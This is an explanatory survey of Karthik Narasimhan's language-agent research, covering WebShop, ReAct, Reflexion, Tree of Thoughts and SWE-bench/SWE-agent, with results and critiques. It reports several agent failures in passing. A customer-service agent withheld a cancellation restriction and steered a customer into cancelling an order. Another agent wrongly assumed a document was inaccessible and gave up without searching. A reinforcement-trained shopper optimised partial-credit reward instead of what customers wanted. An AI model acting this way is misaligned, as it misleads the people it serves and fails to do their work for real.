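# Karthik Narasimhan's research on language agents at Princeton

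## The research group and its first web agent, WebShop

A language agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions in an environment, such as a website, a code repository or an airline's customer database, until the task ends. At each step, the agent receives text describing what is in front of it, writes an action, such as a search query or the name of a button, and receives new text in return. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including every observation, every action and any reasoning the model wrote down. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The number people usually quote is the success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes in full.

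Karthik Narasimhan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, co-authored several of the best-known early language agents and several benchmarks for testing them. He finished a doctorate at MIT in 2017, spent a year at OpenAI, where he contributed to the first GPT language model, and joined Princeton in 2018, according to Princeton University's *Karthik Narasimhan* page. In an interview with Hulette (2019), in *Opening the Door to Our World*, he asked why we can't build machines that, "just like humans, can read manuals" instead of learning every task by trial and error. He is still pursuing roughly this idea, and Princeton University lists his National Science Foundation grant, titled "Reading To Learn", as running to the end of 2027.

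Princeton lists Narasimhan as an associate professor and no longer marks him as on leave. During his leave, he was Head of Research at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Sierra's website still gives him that title, but in a first-person biography on Snorkel AI's website, he dates the job to 2023–25. Most likely he has left Sierra and returned to Princeton, and Sierra has not updated its website.

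### From text games to language models

Narasimhan came to language agents through text adventure games, where the player reads a description of a room and types commands such as "go east". In *Language Understanding for Text-based Games using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Narasimhan, Kulkarni and Barzilay (2015) built a player now known as Text-DQN. One neural network turned the description into a vector, and a second used the vector to estimate how much future reward each verb and each object would bring. The value of "eat apple" was the average of the values for "eat" and "apple". Both networks were trained by reinforcement learning, using only the game's rewards, such as a bonus for finishing a quest or a penalty for falling off a bridge. In a game called Fantasy World, the system learned to complete 96% of quests, compared with 82% for a version that ignored word order and 5% for random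 play. However, it could only combine one verb with one object from a known list.

Commercial games allow far more commands. Zork I recognizes 697 words, which make about 200 billion possible four-word commands, nearly all of them nonsense. In *Keep CALM and Explore*, Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020) used a language model to narrow the choices. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on 426 transcripts of people playing text games, so that it could propose 30 sensible commands at any point (in Zork's living room, "move rug"). A separate reinforcement learning network then learned from the game's score which of the 30 to pick. On 28 games absent from the transcripts, this combination, called CALM, raised the average score by 69% over the previous best method. On eight of them, it beat systems that had the game engine's own list of valid commands. Later agents dropped the second network and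 used the language model both to propose actions and to choose among them, but that required much larger models than GPT-2.

### Who built what

The years below follow Narasimhan's own list of research highlights.

- 2022: Yao, Chen and colleagues, in *WebShop*, built a simulated shopping site. All four authors were at Princeton.
- 2022: Yao, Zhao and colleagues, in *ReAct*, had a language model write out its reasoning between actions. Shunyu Yao did this work during an internship at Google, and five of the seven authors were Google researchers.
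- 2023: Shinn, Berman and colleagues, in *Reflexion*, had agents write notes on their failures before trying again. Noah Shinn was at Northeastern University.
- 2023: Tree of Thoughts, a way of searching through alternative lines of reasoning, and CoALA, a framework for describing agents. Yao was a lead author of both.
- 2023: Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 real software problems for models to fix. Carlos Jimenez and John Yang shared first authorship.
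- 2024: SWE-agent, a system for working on such problems. Yang and Jimenez shared first authorship again.
- 2024: Yao, Shinn and colleagues, in *τ-bench*, tested agents on simulated customers. All four authors gave Sierra as their affiliation, and Yao was there as an intern.

Yao began a Princeton doctorate under Narasimhan in 2019 and later worked at OpenAI on agent products including Operator and Deep Research, according to the profile *执掌腾讯AI的姚顺雨，坐到了马化腾旁边* by 零态LT (2026). Since December 2025 Yao has been chief AI scientist at Tencent, the Chinese internet company. Yang took a master's degree at Princeton under Narasimhan and is now a doctoral student at Stanford. Jimenez started a Princeton doctorate with Narasimhan in 2020 and has since finished it; Jimenez's homepage lists the occupation "AI researcher" but no employer. Howard Chen, the other lead author of WebShop, had Narasimhan and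 Danqi Chen as joint advisers, graduated in 2025 and now works at Engram.

Shinn is the exception, listed in these papers at Northeastern and then Sierra. Only two of Reflexion's six authors, Narasimhan and Yao, were at Princeton, though people sometimes credit the paper to the university. WebShop, SWE-bench and SWE-agent can fairly be called Princeton projects, but the label fits ReAct, Reflexion and τ-bench only loosely. Narasimhan and Yao are authors on all eight projects.

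### How WebShop works

In 2022, it was hard to get feedback for training agents on realistic language. Games scored agents automatically, but their language was narrow. The web had much richer language, but people had to judge how well an agent had done, as human graders did for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web to answer questions. Yao and colleagues tried to combine realistic language with automatic scoring by building a working shopping website. They filled it with 1,181,436 fashion, makeup, electronics, furniture and food products scraped from amazon.com, then paid crowd workers to write 12,087 shopping instructions. Each worker saw one target product and described it in a sentence or two, without simply repeating its title.

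The site has four kinds of page: search, results, item and item details. On the search page, an agent can search for any text, and on the other pages it chooses a button, such as a product, a size, "back to search" or "buy". The episode ends when the agent buys a product.

The search engine mostly just matches words, and it returns at most 50 products. If an agent searches with the whole instruction, the target product is among the first ten results about a third of the time, and more than half the time it is not among the 50. A good shopper therefore rewrites the query. One human expert looking for blackout shades "66 inches in width and 66 inches in height" got poor results, noticed how sellers write dimensions, and searched again for "66 x 66 blackout shades".

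Scoring depends on information that the agent never sees. Each product carries a few hidden attributes, short phrases such as "waterproof" drawn from a pool of 670. Yao and colleagues extracted candidate phrases from the product texts with a word-frequency statistic and weeded them by hand. They also recorded which attributes, which options (size, color and so on) and what price limit each instruction contained. When the agent buys something, the program computes a reward between 0 and 1:

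$$r = r_{\text{type}} \times \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price met (1 or 0)}}{\text{attributes requested} + \text{options requested} + 1}$$

The factor in front, r_type, reduces the reward when the agent buys the wrong type of product. It is 1 for a good match and falls to 0.5, 0.1 or 0 as the product's title and category become less similar to the target's. Without it, an agent could earn points for buying a very different product that shares some of the target's attributes. For example, butter and plant-based meat can both be cruelty-free, non-GMO and sold in packs of two.

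Take an instruction from the paper, which asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, with puffy soles, for under 90 dollars. Behind it are two attributes ("waterproof" and "soft sole"), one option (the color) and the price limit, so the denominator is 4. Suppose the agent buys a waterproof, soft-soled sneaker for 70 dollars, and it is red. The type factor is 1, both attributes match, the color does not and the price does:

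$$r = 1 \times \frac{2 + 0 + 1}{4} = \frac{3}{4}$$

That purchase adds 75 points to the agent's average task score, which is the reward multiplied by 100. It adds nothing to the success rate, because only a reward of exactly 1 counts as a success. (The agent need not find the very product the worker had in mind. Any sneaker that meets every condition earns the full reward.)

### How well the agents shopped

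The simplest agent in the study always searched for the instruction word for word and bought the first result. The learned agents used two language models, BART and BERT, both small by later standards. BART learned to write search queries and BERT learned to choose buttons, both by imitating 1,012 recorded human shopping trips. For the last version, Yao and colleagues trained BERT further by reinforcement learning, using WebShop's reward. They kept BART frozen and let BERT pick from BART's ten best queries, an arrangement they borrowed from CALM.

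They tested everything on 500 instructions held out of training. They also ran the agents, without further training, on the real amazon.com and ebay.com with 100 instructions and scored the purchases by hand.

| | Task score, WebShop | Success, WebShop | Success, Amazon | Success, eBay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 45.6 | 9.6% | 19% | 7% |
| Imitation | 59.9 | 29.1% | 27% | 21% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7% | 25% | 21% |
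| Humans (experts on WebShop, crowd workers elsewhere) | 82.1 | 59.6% | 65% | 40% |

Reinforcement learning raised the task score but left the success rate unchanged or very slightly lower, so the best trained agent depends on the metric. The trajectories suggest why. After reinforcement learning, the agent made about half as many moves per trip, looked at fewer products, and matched more attributes but fewer options. The reward gives partial credit, so a quick purchase of roughly the right product earns most of it. Going back to select the right size takes extra steps for the last quarter of a point. The agent therefore improved its average reward, which doesn't quite match what a customer wants. Reinforcement learning without the human examples did worse than the fixed rule.

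To find out where the agent was failing, Yao and colleagues wrote a program that could see the hidden attributes and try every product and option in a set of search results. Using the trained agent's queries, this program succeeded 84.2% of the time. So the agent's searches usually turned up a suitable product, and its failures came mostly from not picking that product or not selecting the right options. The comparison slightly favors the program, which needed hundreds or thousands of steps per purchase, but the gap is too big for that to matter much.

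The human figure also needs careful reading, because the "experts" were the seven best of 13 trained crowd workers, and their individual success rates ranged from 10% to 69.5%. The average across all the workers who took the test was 50%. Many failures came from impatience, with workers searching once, clicking on something plausible and buying it.

Some of the apparent failures came from the scoring rule, which matches exact phrases, so a product described as "easy carry" earns nothing toward "lightweight". When the team rescored 100 expert trips by hand, allowing synonyms, the average score rose from 81.5 to 89.9. For 100 trips by average workers, it rose only from 74.9 to 76.3. Exact matching seems to penalize careful shoppers most. If so, the true gap between experts and agents was probably larger than the table shows, though nobody rescored the agents' trips this way.

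In an encouraging but limited trial on real websites, an agent trained on a frozen copy of a shop kept most of its skill despite different products and a different search engine. It took under 8 seconds per task, while people took 815. Yao and colleagues say the learned agents beat a fixed rule, which was to buy the first search result, by a large margin. That is true of task score, where the agent with reinforcement learning got 65.9 on Amazon against the rule's 45.8. But its success rate there was 25% against 19%, and with 100 tasks a six-point difference could easily be luck. Amazon's search engine is good enough that buying the first result works fairly often. The difference on eBay, 21% against 7%, is less likely to be luck. The agents couldn't make real purchases, because they could only search and open product pages on the live sites, and the researchers' software intercepted every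 click on "buy".

WebShop is a limited simulation of shopping. Some requested attributes, such as "easy to use", are too generic to rule out many products. Some options are so specific ("d17(dedicated right, back)") that an agent can find the product from that string alone and ignore the rest of the request. Product photographs hardly mattered, since removing them lowered the imitation agent's success rate by less than one percentage point.

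WebShop's automatic score influenced later work more than its shopping task did. Reinforcement learning ran for 100,000 steps in WebShop, which would have been impractical if a person had to grade each purchase. The score depends only on what the agent finally bought, so an agent may take any route, including ones the designers never thought of. Anyone with a new agent can also run it on the same instructions and compare its score directly with earlier ones. The first big comparison of this kind came within months, when Yao and colleagues gave ReAct's large language model one or two worked examples and no training on WebShop. Its success rate was 10 percentage points higher than that of the trained agents. The group's later benchmarks also score results automatically. SWE-bench runs a project's tests on the repaired code, and τ-bench compares the final state of a database with the correct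 one.

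## How the agents reason: ReAct, Reflexion, Tree of Thoughts and CoALA

The trained agents in WebShop chose each click directly from the current page, without writing out any reasoning. By 2022, researchers knew that language models did better at arithmetic and other multi-step problems when they wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, a technique known as chain of thought. But a model reasoning this way relies on what it learned in training, so if it gets a fact wrong early on, the later steps build on that error. ReAct (from "reason" and "act") combined reasoning with action. The agent writes a thought, acts, reads the result and then writes another thought.

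### How ReAct works

Yao and colleagues began with the standard description of an agent. At step $t$ the agent has a context $c_t$, which holds everything it has seen and done so far, and it picks an action from a set $A$. In WebShop, $A$ consists of searches and button presses. ReAct enlarges this set:

$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

$L$ is the space of language, so the agent can now also act by writing any text. An action from $A$ goes to the environment, which returns an observation. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$ is only added to the context, giving $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, and does not affect the environment or produce an observation. The model then reads the thought when it chooses what to do next.

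There are too many possible sentences for an agent to learn by trial and error which ones help. Yao and colleagues therefore used PaLM-540B, a large Google model that could already write sensible sentences, and showed it the format by few-shot prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the model's input without changing its weights. People made the examples by solving some tasks and typing their thoughts above their actions.

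To answer questions, the agent could take three actions on Wikipedia. *Search* returns the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if the page doesn't exist. *Lookup* finds the next sentence containing a given phrase on the page, like Ctrl+F in a browser. *Finish* submits an answer.

In one worked example, the agent is asked about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. It must find the elevation range of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into. Its first thought is a plan to search for the orogeny, find the area, then find its elevation. The agent searches for "Colorado orogeny" and gets an introduction that doesn't mention an eastern sector. It notes this in its second thought and looks up "eastern sector", which returns a sentence about the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" returns a page explaining that the name covers two different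 regions, so the agent's next thought is to try "High Plains (United States)". That search returns the figures, 1,800 to 7,000 feet, and the agent finishes.

### What the thoughts were worth

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, and on Fever, where the model judges whether Wikipedia supports a claim. All rows but the last show results for PaLM-540B.

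| | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | Fever, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Chain of thought, majority of 21 samples | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then majority vote if it runs out of steps | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote, then ReAct if the samples disagree | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best trained system | 67.5 | 89.5 |

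On HotpotQA, ReAct, which let a model consult Wikipedia, did slightly worse than chain of thought, in which the same model reasoned from memory. Yao and colleagues read 50 right and 50 wrong answers from each method. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, against 16% for chain of thought, and one common pattern was an agent repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. Looking things up eliminated the failures caused by invention, but the rigid format and deliberately weak search tool introduced about as many others. Exact-match scoring also hides some of the benefit, since 14% of chain of thought's correct answers rested on something invented, compared with 6% of ReAct's.

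ReAct did much better in ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated house. The agent gets a goal such as examining a paper under a desk lamp, and there may be more than 50 places to look. Here the model decided when to write a thought, which might be that desk lamps are usually on desks. Yao and colleagues tried six prompts on 134 games. ReAct won 71% of them with the best prompt and 57% on average. With the thoughts deleted from the same examples, the agent won 45% at best. BUTLER, an agent trained on 100,000 expert games per task type, won 37%. The comparison with and without thoughts is more convincing, because BUTLER wasn't the strongest trained agent available. A version of GPT-2 trained on only 3,553 games had already done much better, which the paper mentions in a footnote.

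On WebShop, ReAct succeeded 40.0% of the time. Acting alone succeeded 30.1% of the time, about as often as the trained agents, so nearly all of ReAct's lead over those agents came from the thoughts.

Yao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the thoughts mattered. They rewrote the thoughts in the ALFWorld examples to include only a breakdown of the goal and the current subgoal, removing any reasoning about when a subgoal was complete, what came next or where an object was likely to be. The best prompt's success rate fell from 71% to 53%.

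### Thoughts or examples?

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, argued that the thoughts had little to do with it. In ALFWorld, both worked examples always came from the same type of task as the test, so an agent about to heat an apple had just read two accounts of heating something. They suspected that the model was mostly copying, and they changed the prompts in various ways to find out. In the journal version, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, added a control with no thoughts. These are their success rates on ALFWorld, in percent:

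| | Actions only | ReAct | All thoughts at the start | Placebo thoughts | Both examples from another task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50 | 30 | 6.6 |

(A placebo thought contains nothing about the task, only advice such as to take a deep breath.)

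The most damaging results are in the last column, where every model nearly always failed when given examples from another type of task, even though the house and the commands worked the same way. In a separate test, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate dropped from 52% to 9% when its examples showed how to put one object somewhere and the task was to put two. Yao and colleagues had never tried mismatched examples. Anyone using ReAct with these models needed to write new examples for each kind of task.

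But similarity can't explain the gain that ReAct reported. The acting-only prompts for PaLM contained the same examples minus the thoughts, so they resembled the test tasks just as closely, and PaLM still did far worse with them. The critique does establish that the gain didn't carry over reliably to later models. Thoughts appeared to help GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude and to hurt GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4 and Claude played only 60 games each, so Claude's 13-point improvement could be due to chance, but GPT-4's 43-point loss is too large for chance to explain.

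The critics also claimed that the content of the thoughts hardly matters and that the thoughts don't need to come between actions. The first claim doesn't hold for Claude, whose success rate fell by almost half with placebo thoughts. The second has better support, though an agent that does all its thinking at the start still reasons before it acts.

Their WebShop results are largely inconclusive, because every model scored 8% or less with or without thoughts. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their randomly chosen shopping instructions had less in common with the example than the original ones did. This seems unlikely to fully explain the low scores, since Yao and colleagues also used a single example for 500 varied instructions. Output format may also have contributed. In ALFWorld, GPT-4o scored zero in every condition because it kept adding explanations that the game couldn't parse.

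Kim, Rhee and colleagues (2025) got much better results with the same model in *ReflAct*. GPT-4o won 76.1% of ALFWorld games without thoughts and 85.1% with ReAct. Llama 3.1 70B went from 53.7% to 81.3%, and two smaller models also improved. When the agent planned once at the start and then only acted, GPT-4o won 85.8% and Llama 81.3%. So reasoning did help newer models, and the critics were probably right that it makes little difference in ALFWorld whether the reasoning comes all at once. Planning once should work less well for HotpotQA, where the second search often depends on what the first one found, but neither group tested that.

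Kim and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B spread its probability over several actions without thoughts, but nearly always committed to one after a thought, so a bad thought did real harm. In one game, the agent needed a bar of soap, found only a soap bottle in a cabinet, put it back, and then planned to search the same cabinet again. Their alternative, ReflAct, had the agent describe its situation in relation to its goal before each action, instead of planning the next step. With ReflAct, GPT-4o won 93.3% of games.

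Formatting trouble has persisted with newer models. In *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), ReAct won 61% of ALFWorld games with the open model Qwen3-235B, compared with 89% to 97% for three more elaborate methods. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, it produced no usable score because the agents got stuck repeating commands the game didn't recognize. Some researchers now avoid the problem of matching examples. The ALFWorld agent in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026), for example, gets written instructions to think, act and observe, plus a list of available actions each turn.

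### Reflexion: notes for the next attempt

A ReAct agent that fails a task and tries again starts from nothing, and may well make the same mistake. Reflexion gives it a memory. Shinn and colleagues split the work among three components:

1. An actor, often a ReAct agent, attempts the task.
2. An evaluator judges the attempt. It can be another language model, a set of software tests or a simple rule.
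3. If the attempt failed, a self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the verdict and any earlier notes, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do differently.

The environment then resets, and the actor tries again with the notes in its context. The system keeps only the last one to three notes because models in 2023 could not process very long inputs. Shinn and colleagues call the method "verbal reinforcement" because the notes replace the weight updates used in ordinary reinforcement learning.

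In ALFWorld, the evaluator was a rule that stopped the agent if it kept repeating an action with the same result or took more than 30 actions. Over 12 trials, the agent completed 130 of the 134 games. ReAct with the same chances to retry, but no notes, stopped improving after six or seven trials and finished about 22 percentage points lower. Many of its failures began when the agent acted as if it were holding an object it had never picked up, and the notes removed almost all of these failures. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Reflexion wrote its own tests, used them to revise its code and solved 91%, compared with 80% for the previous best, GPT-4.

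The 130 games are not comparable with ReAct's 71%, which came from a single attempt at each game. Reflexion also needs a signal that an attempt has failed. In the HotpotQA experiments, a program checked each answer against the correct one and told the agent whether to try again, which is possible only when the answer is already known. The self-criticism itself does seem to help, however. When the agent already had the relevant passages, it scored 8 points higher if shown its notes and its last attempt than if shown the last attempt alone.

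Reflexion's notes help only with the task they were written about. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* pairs its actor with a reflector that analyzes batches of training games, then tests the actor on different games, so the lessons have to be general enough to apply to both.

### Tree of Thoughts: searching through partial solutions

Chain of thought and ReAct both follow a single line of reasoning. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lets the model generate several continuations at each step, evaluate them and abandon the bad ones. Users of the method must choose how large a step counts as one "thought", how the model generates candidate thoughts, how it evaluates them, and which search algorithm to use to select the next thought to explore.

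Their clearest test was the Game of 24, where the player must combine four numbers into 24 using basic arithmetic. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Each thought is one equation, such as 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. The search then runs as follows:

1. GPT-4 proposes several possible next equations from each position.
2. For each resulting position, GPT-4 says whether the remaining numbers can "surely", "maybe" or "impossibly" reach 24. It does this three times, and the program turns the answers into a score.
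3. The program keeps the five best positions and discards the rest.
4. After three rounds only one number is left in each position, and the program asks GPT-4 to write out the best solution.

This is breadth-first search. For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues instead used depth-first search, which follows the most promising branch until the model rates it as hopeless and then backs up.

On 100 fairly hard puzzles from the Game of 24, GPT-4 solved 4% with chain of thought and 74% with Tree of Thoughts. About 60% of the chains had already gone wrong after the first equation, and a model writing straight through cannot go back and correct the mistake. With 100 tries per puzzle, chain of thought still reached only 49%, even counting a puzzle as solved if any try was right. Tree of Thoughts takes dozens of calls to the model for each puzzle. The Game of 24 also suits it unusually well, because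 the game divides into three steps and it is often easy to tell from the remaining numbers whether a position is hopeless.

### CoALA: a common description

By mid-2023 there were many such systems, each with its own vocabulary. Theodore Sumers, Yao, Narasimhan and Thomas Griffiths proposed CoALA (*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*), a three-part framework meant to describe them all in the same terms, partly borrowed from older psychological models of the mind.

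*Memory* is either working memory, which holds what the agent needs for the current decision, or long-term memory. Long-term memory may contain past experiences, facts about the world, and procedures, which include the agent's code and the model's weights.

*Actions* are either external, which affect the environment, or internal. The internal actions are reasoning, which updates working memory; retrieval, which reads from long-term memory; and learning, which writes to long-term memory.

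The *decision procedure* is a loop. The agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out, then starts again with what it has observed.

In these terms, a ReAct agent can reason and act externally but has no long-term memory that it can write to, and it carries out the first action it proposes. Reflexion adds learning through its notes. Tree of Thoughts has an elaborate decision procedure, but its only external action is to submit an answer. CoALA reports no experiments, so its main result is this classification. It was useful in practice because it pointed to combinations that few people had tried, such as agents that rewrite their own procedures or decide what to remember.

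### From prompted to trained reasoning

All of these methods left the model's weights fixed, but results in the ReAct paper suggested that training would work better. With PaLM models of 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods on HotpotQA. Yao and colleagues then trained these models on 3,000 successful ReAct trajectories, and ReAct became the best of the four. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat the prompted 62-billion-parameter model, whichever prompting method was used. The team suggested reinforcement learning as a next step.

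AI companies have since done roughly this. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Within that chain they often try an approach, check it and back up, so much of what Tree of Thoughts did with a separate program now happens inside the model. As *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, an agent built on such a model writes a chain of thought at every turn, then calls a tool or gives its final response, and any result from the tool joins the context. This is ReAct's loop without the worked examples. (SWE-agent, the group's software agent from 2024, still used the prompted version.)

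The thoughts between actions seem to matter during training too. *PRIOR* (2026) trained models on demonstrations of tool use and then applied reinforcement learning. Cutting intermediate reasoning steps out of the demonstrations made the final models less accurate, even when the total amount of reasoning before tool calls stayed about the same. Models apparently learn from seeing why each call follows from the evidence so far.

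*ToolSearcher* (2026) compared three general-purpose models with their built-in thinking switched on and off, and found that thinking did not improve their choice of tools overall. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes some ways thinking goes wrong. One agent did a calculation in its reasoning, got it wrong and never ran the code that would have given the right answer. Another reasoned that an online document must be inaccessible and gave up without searching for it. ReAct was supposed to prevent such errors by making the agent check its beliefs against the world, but an agent that trusts its own reasoning enough may never check.

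In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) found a further problem in customer service when they made five models write a private thought before every step. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, four of the five did worse. GPT-5 fell from 74.8% to 69.6%, though it can already reason before it responds, so its drop may reflect too much thinking. Results elsewhere were mixed, and GPT-4.1 improved from 44% to 52% on airline tasks. In one retail conversation, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose from a larger order. The agent without forced thoughts explained that it could only cancel the whole order, and the customer decided to keep the order. The agent with forced thoughts planned the cancellation privately, never mentioned the restriction, and got the customer's agreement to cancel. Adding a prompt that told agents to share such information removed much of the harm from forced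 thinking.

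## SWE-bench and SWE-agent: testing agents on real software bugs

Programming suits language agents because a computer can run the code they write and return the results. Reflexion used this feedback to revise short Python functions, but in mid-2023 most coding benchmarks still gave a model only one chance to read an instruction and write the code. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) turned three of these benchmarks into environments, one each for Linux shell commands, SQL database queries and Python. The agent's actions are pieces of code, and its observations are the output from running them.

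GPT-4 answered 9.1% of the SQL questions in one try and 73.7% with up to ten. Part of that gain came from the setup, since a model with only one try had to write its query without first looking at the database's tables. The program also ended the ten-try task as soon as an answer was right, so the agent never had to decide whether it was finished. Models still gained a lot from extra turns when Yang and colleagues told them what all the tables contained.

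### How SWE-bench works

InterCode's tasks were small, usually a single query or a line of shell commands. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues wanted tasks from programmers' real work, so they turned to GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. A user reports a bug or requests a feature by opening an "issue". A programmer responds with a "pull request", a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. A merged pull request therefore supplies a real problem and a solution that the maintainers accepted.

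The team collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects, including the web framework Django and the plotting library matplotlib. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, since changing the tests suggests that the programmer had written a test for the fix. They then ran the tests with and without the fix, and kept a task only if the software installed properly and at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

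For each task, the model receives the issue, which averages 195 words, and the project's code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines in about 3,000 files. It must produce a patch, a file specifying which lines to add and remove. The original human fix, called the gold patch, changes about 33 lines on average. The model does not receive the gold patch or the tests.

SWE-bench grades a patch by applying it and running two groups of tests. The first group contains tests that failed before the gold patch and passed after it, which check whether the problem is fixed. The second contains tests that already passed before the fix, a median of 51 per task, which check that the model hasn't broken anything else. If any test in either group fails, the task counts as unresolved, so SWE-bench gives no partial credit, unlike WebShop.

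### The first results

No model in 2023 could read a codebase of 438,000 lines at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a keyword search to select files that resembled the issue, then asked the model to write the patch in a single response. The best model in the original study, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks.

The search caused some of these failures, since with a typical limit on length it found none of the right files for almost half the tasks. But Claude 2 still resolved only 4.8% of tasks when the researchers gave it exactly the files that the gold patch edits, and only 5.9% when they cut those files down to the code around the edits. In one case, a model the team had trained found the right function in Sphinx, a documentation tool, but rewrote it as if a certain setting were always on, so the fix failed a test with the setting off.

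These models could not open another file, try out a change or run any code. A programmer with the same limits would also do badly, though probably better than the models did.

### SWE-agent and the agent-computer interface

The next step was to let the model explore the code as an agent. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) first gave GPT-4 Turbo an ordinary Linux shell, a setup adapted from InterCode. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 relatively self-contained bug fixes, the shell agent solved 11.0%, compared with 2.7% for the same model using keyword search and a single attempt.

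But in the shell, a search could return pages of irrelevant lines, and changing several lines in the middle of a file took awkward commands that printed nothing when they finished, so the agent couldn't tell whether an edit had worked. Human programmers avoid these problems by using code editors. Yang and colleagues built something comparable for language models, which they called an agent-computer interface. It defines which commands an agent can use and how it sees the computer's responses.

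An agent using SWE-agent to fix a bug might begin by searching a folder for a function that the issue mentions. The search command lists up to 50 matches. If there are more, it lists none and prompts the agent to narrow the search. The agent then opens a file, and the viewer shows 100 numbered lines and the number of lines above and below them. To change lines 404 to 407, the agent writes "edit 404:407" followed by the new text. Before accepting the edit, the system runs a linter, a program that detects errors such as a missing bracket. If the linter finds a serious error, the system discards the edit, shows the error and prompts the agent to try again. Otherwise it immediately shows the revised lines.

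At every step the agent writes a thought and then a command, as in ReAct. The system keeps the last five observations in full and shortens older ones to a single line, which saves space and stops the agent from relying on outdated views of a file.

With this interface, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of Lite and 12.5% of the full benchmark, where the previous best was 3.8%. The paper reports that SWE-agent outperformed a shell agent by 10.7 percentage points, but only SWE-agent had a worked demonstration in its prompt. The gap was 7 points when both had a demonstration and 9 when neither did.

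The team also removed or changed parts of the interface to see which ones mattered:

- Without the edit command, the success rate on Lite fell from 18.0% to 10.3%. With the edit command but no linter, it was 15.0%.
- A search tool that showed matches one at a time, as many human editors do, reduced it to 12.0%. Removing the search commands altogether reduced it only to 15.7%.
- Showing 30 lines of a file instead of 100 gave 14.3%, and showing the whole file gave 12.7%.

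The linter's three-point gain on Lite amounts to nine tasks, so it could be partly luck. Without the edit command, the agent solved 23 fewer tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance. The finding about search is the most interesting, because agents did worse with a search tool that people find convenient than with none. They went through every match and used up their budget, whereas a person would have skimmed a few and given up.

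Editing remained difficult even with the linter. In just over half of the runs on the full benchmark, the agent made at least one edit that the system rejected. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure. Long strings of failed edits accounted for 23.4% of the unsolved Lite tasks. About half of the failures, however, came from fixes that were wrong or too narrow, rather than from problems with the interface.

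### Do stronger models still need the interface?

The same team later returned to a plain shell with mini-SWE-agent, about 100 lines of Python that run a model's shell commands in a loop, with no special search, viewer or editor. Its project page, *mini swe agent*, reports a score of over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of the benchmark. The SWE-bench website now uses mini-SWE-agent to compare language models, because the program is so simple that differences in scores come mostly from the models.

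In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 led that comparison with 76.8%, in results charted by the programmer Simon Willison. Using only a shell, it came within about four points of the best score for any system at about that time, 80.9%. In 2024, the shell agent had solved only three-fifths as many Lite tasks as SWE-agent.

This suggests that stronger models need less help from an interface, though some of them clearly still benefit. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known as CAIS, ran several OpenAI models on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares their success rates in a plain terminal with those in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding agent:

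| | Terminal only | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

The two smaller models gained about three times as much as the largest, and the older GPT-5 gained 25 points. Anthropic's models showed no such dependence. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% in the terminal, slightly above the 53.4% that Anthropic reported with its own setup.

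Strength may not be the whole explanation, because AI companies can train their models to use particular tools. The research group Epoch AI gives every model it tests two file-editing tools besides the shell, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A GPT model may do better in Codex simply because it was trained there. If so, interface design still matters, but much of the work of fitting model and interface together now happens in training. SWE-agent's researchers couldn't change the model, so they had to do all of that work by designing the interface.

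### SWE-bench Verified and its flaws

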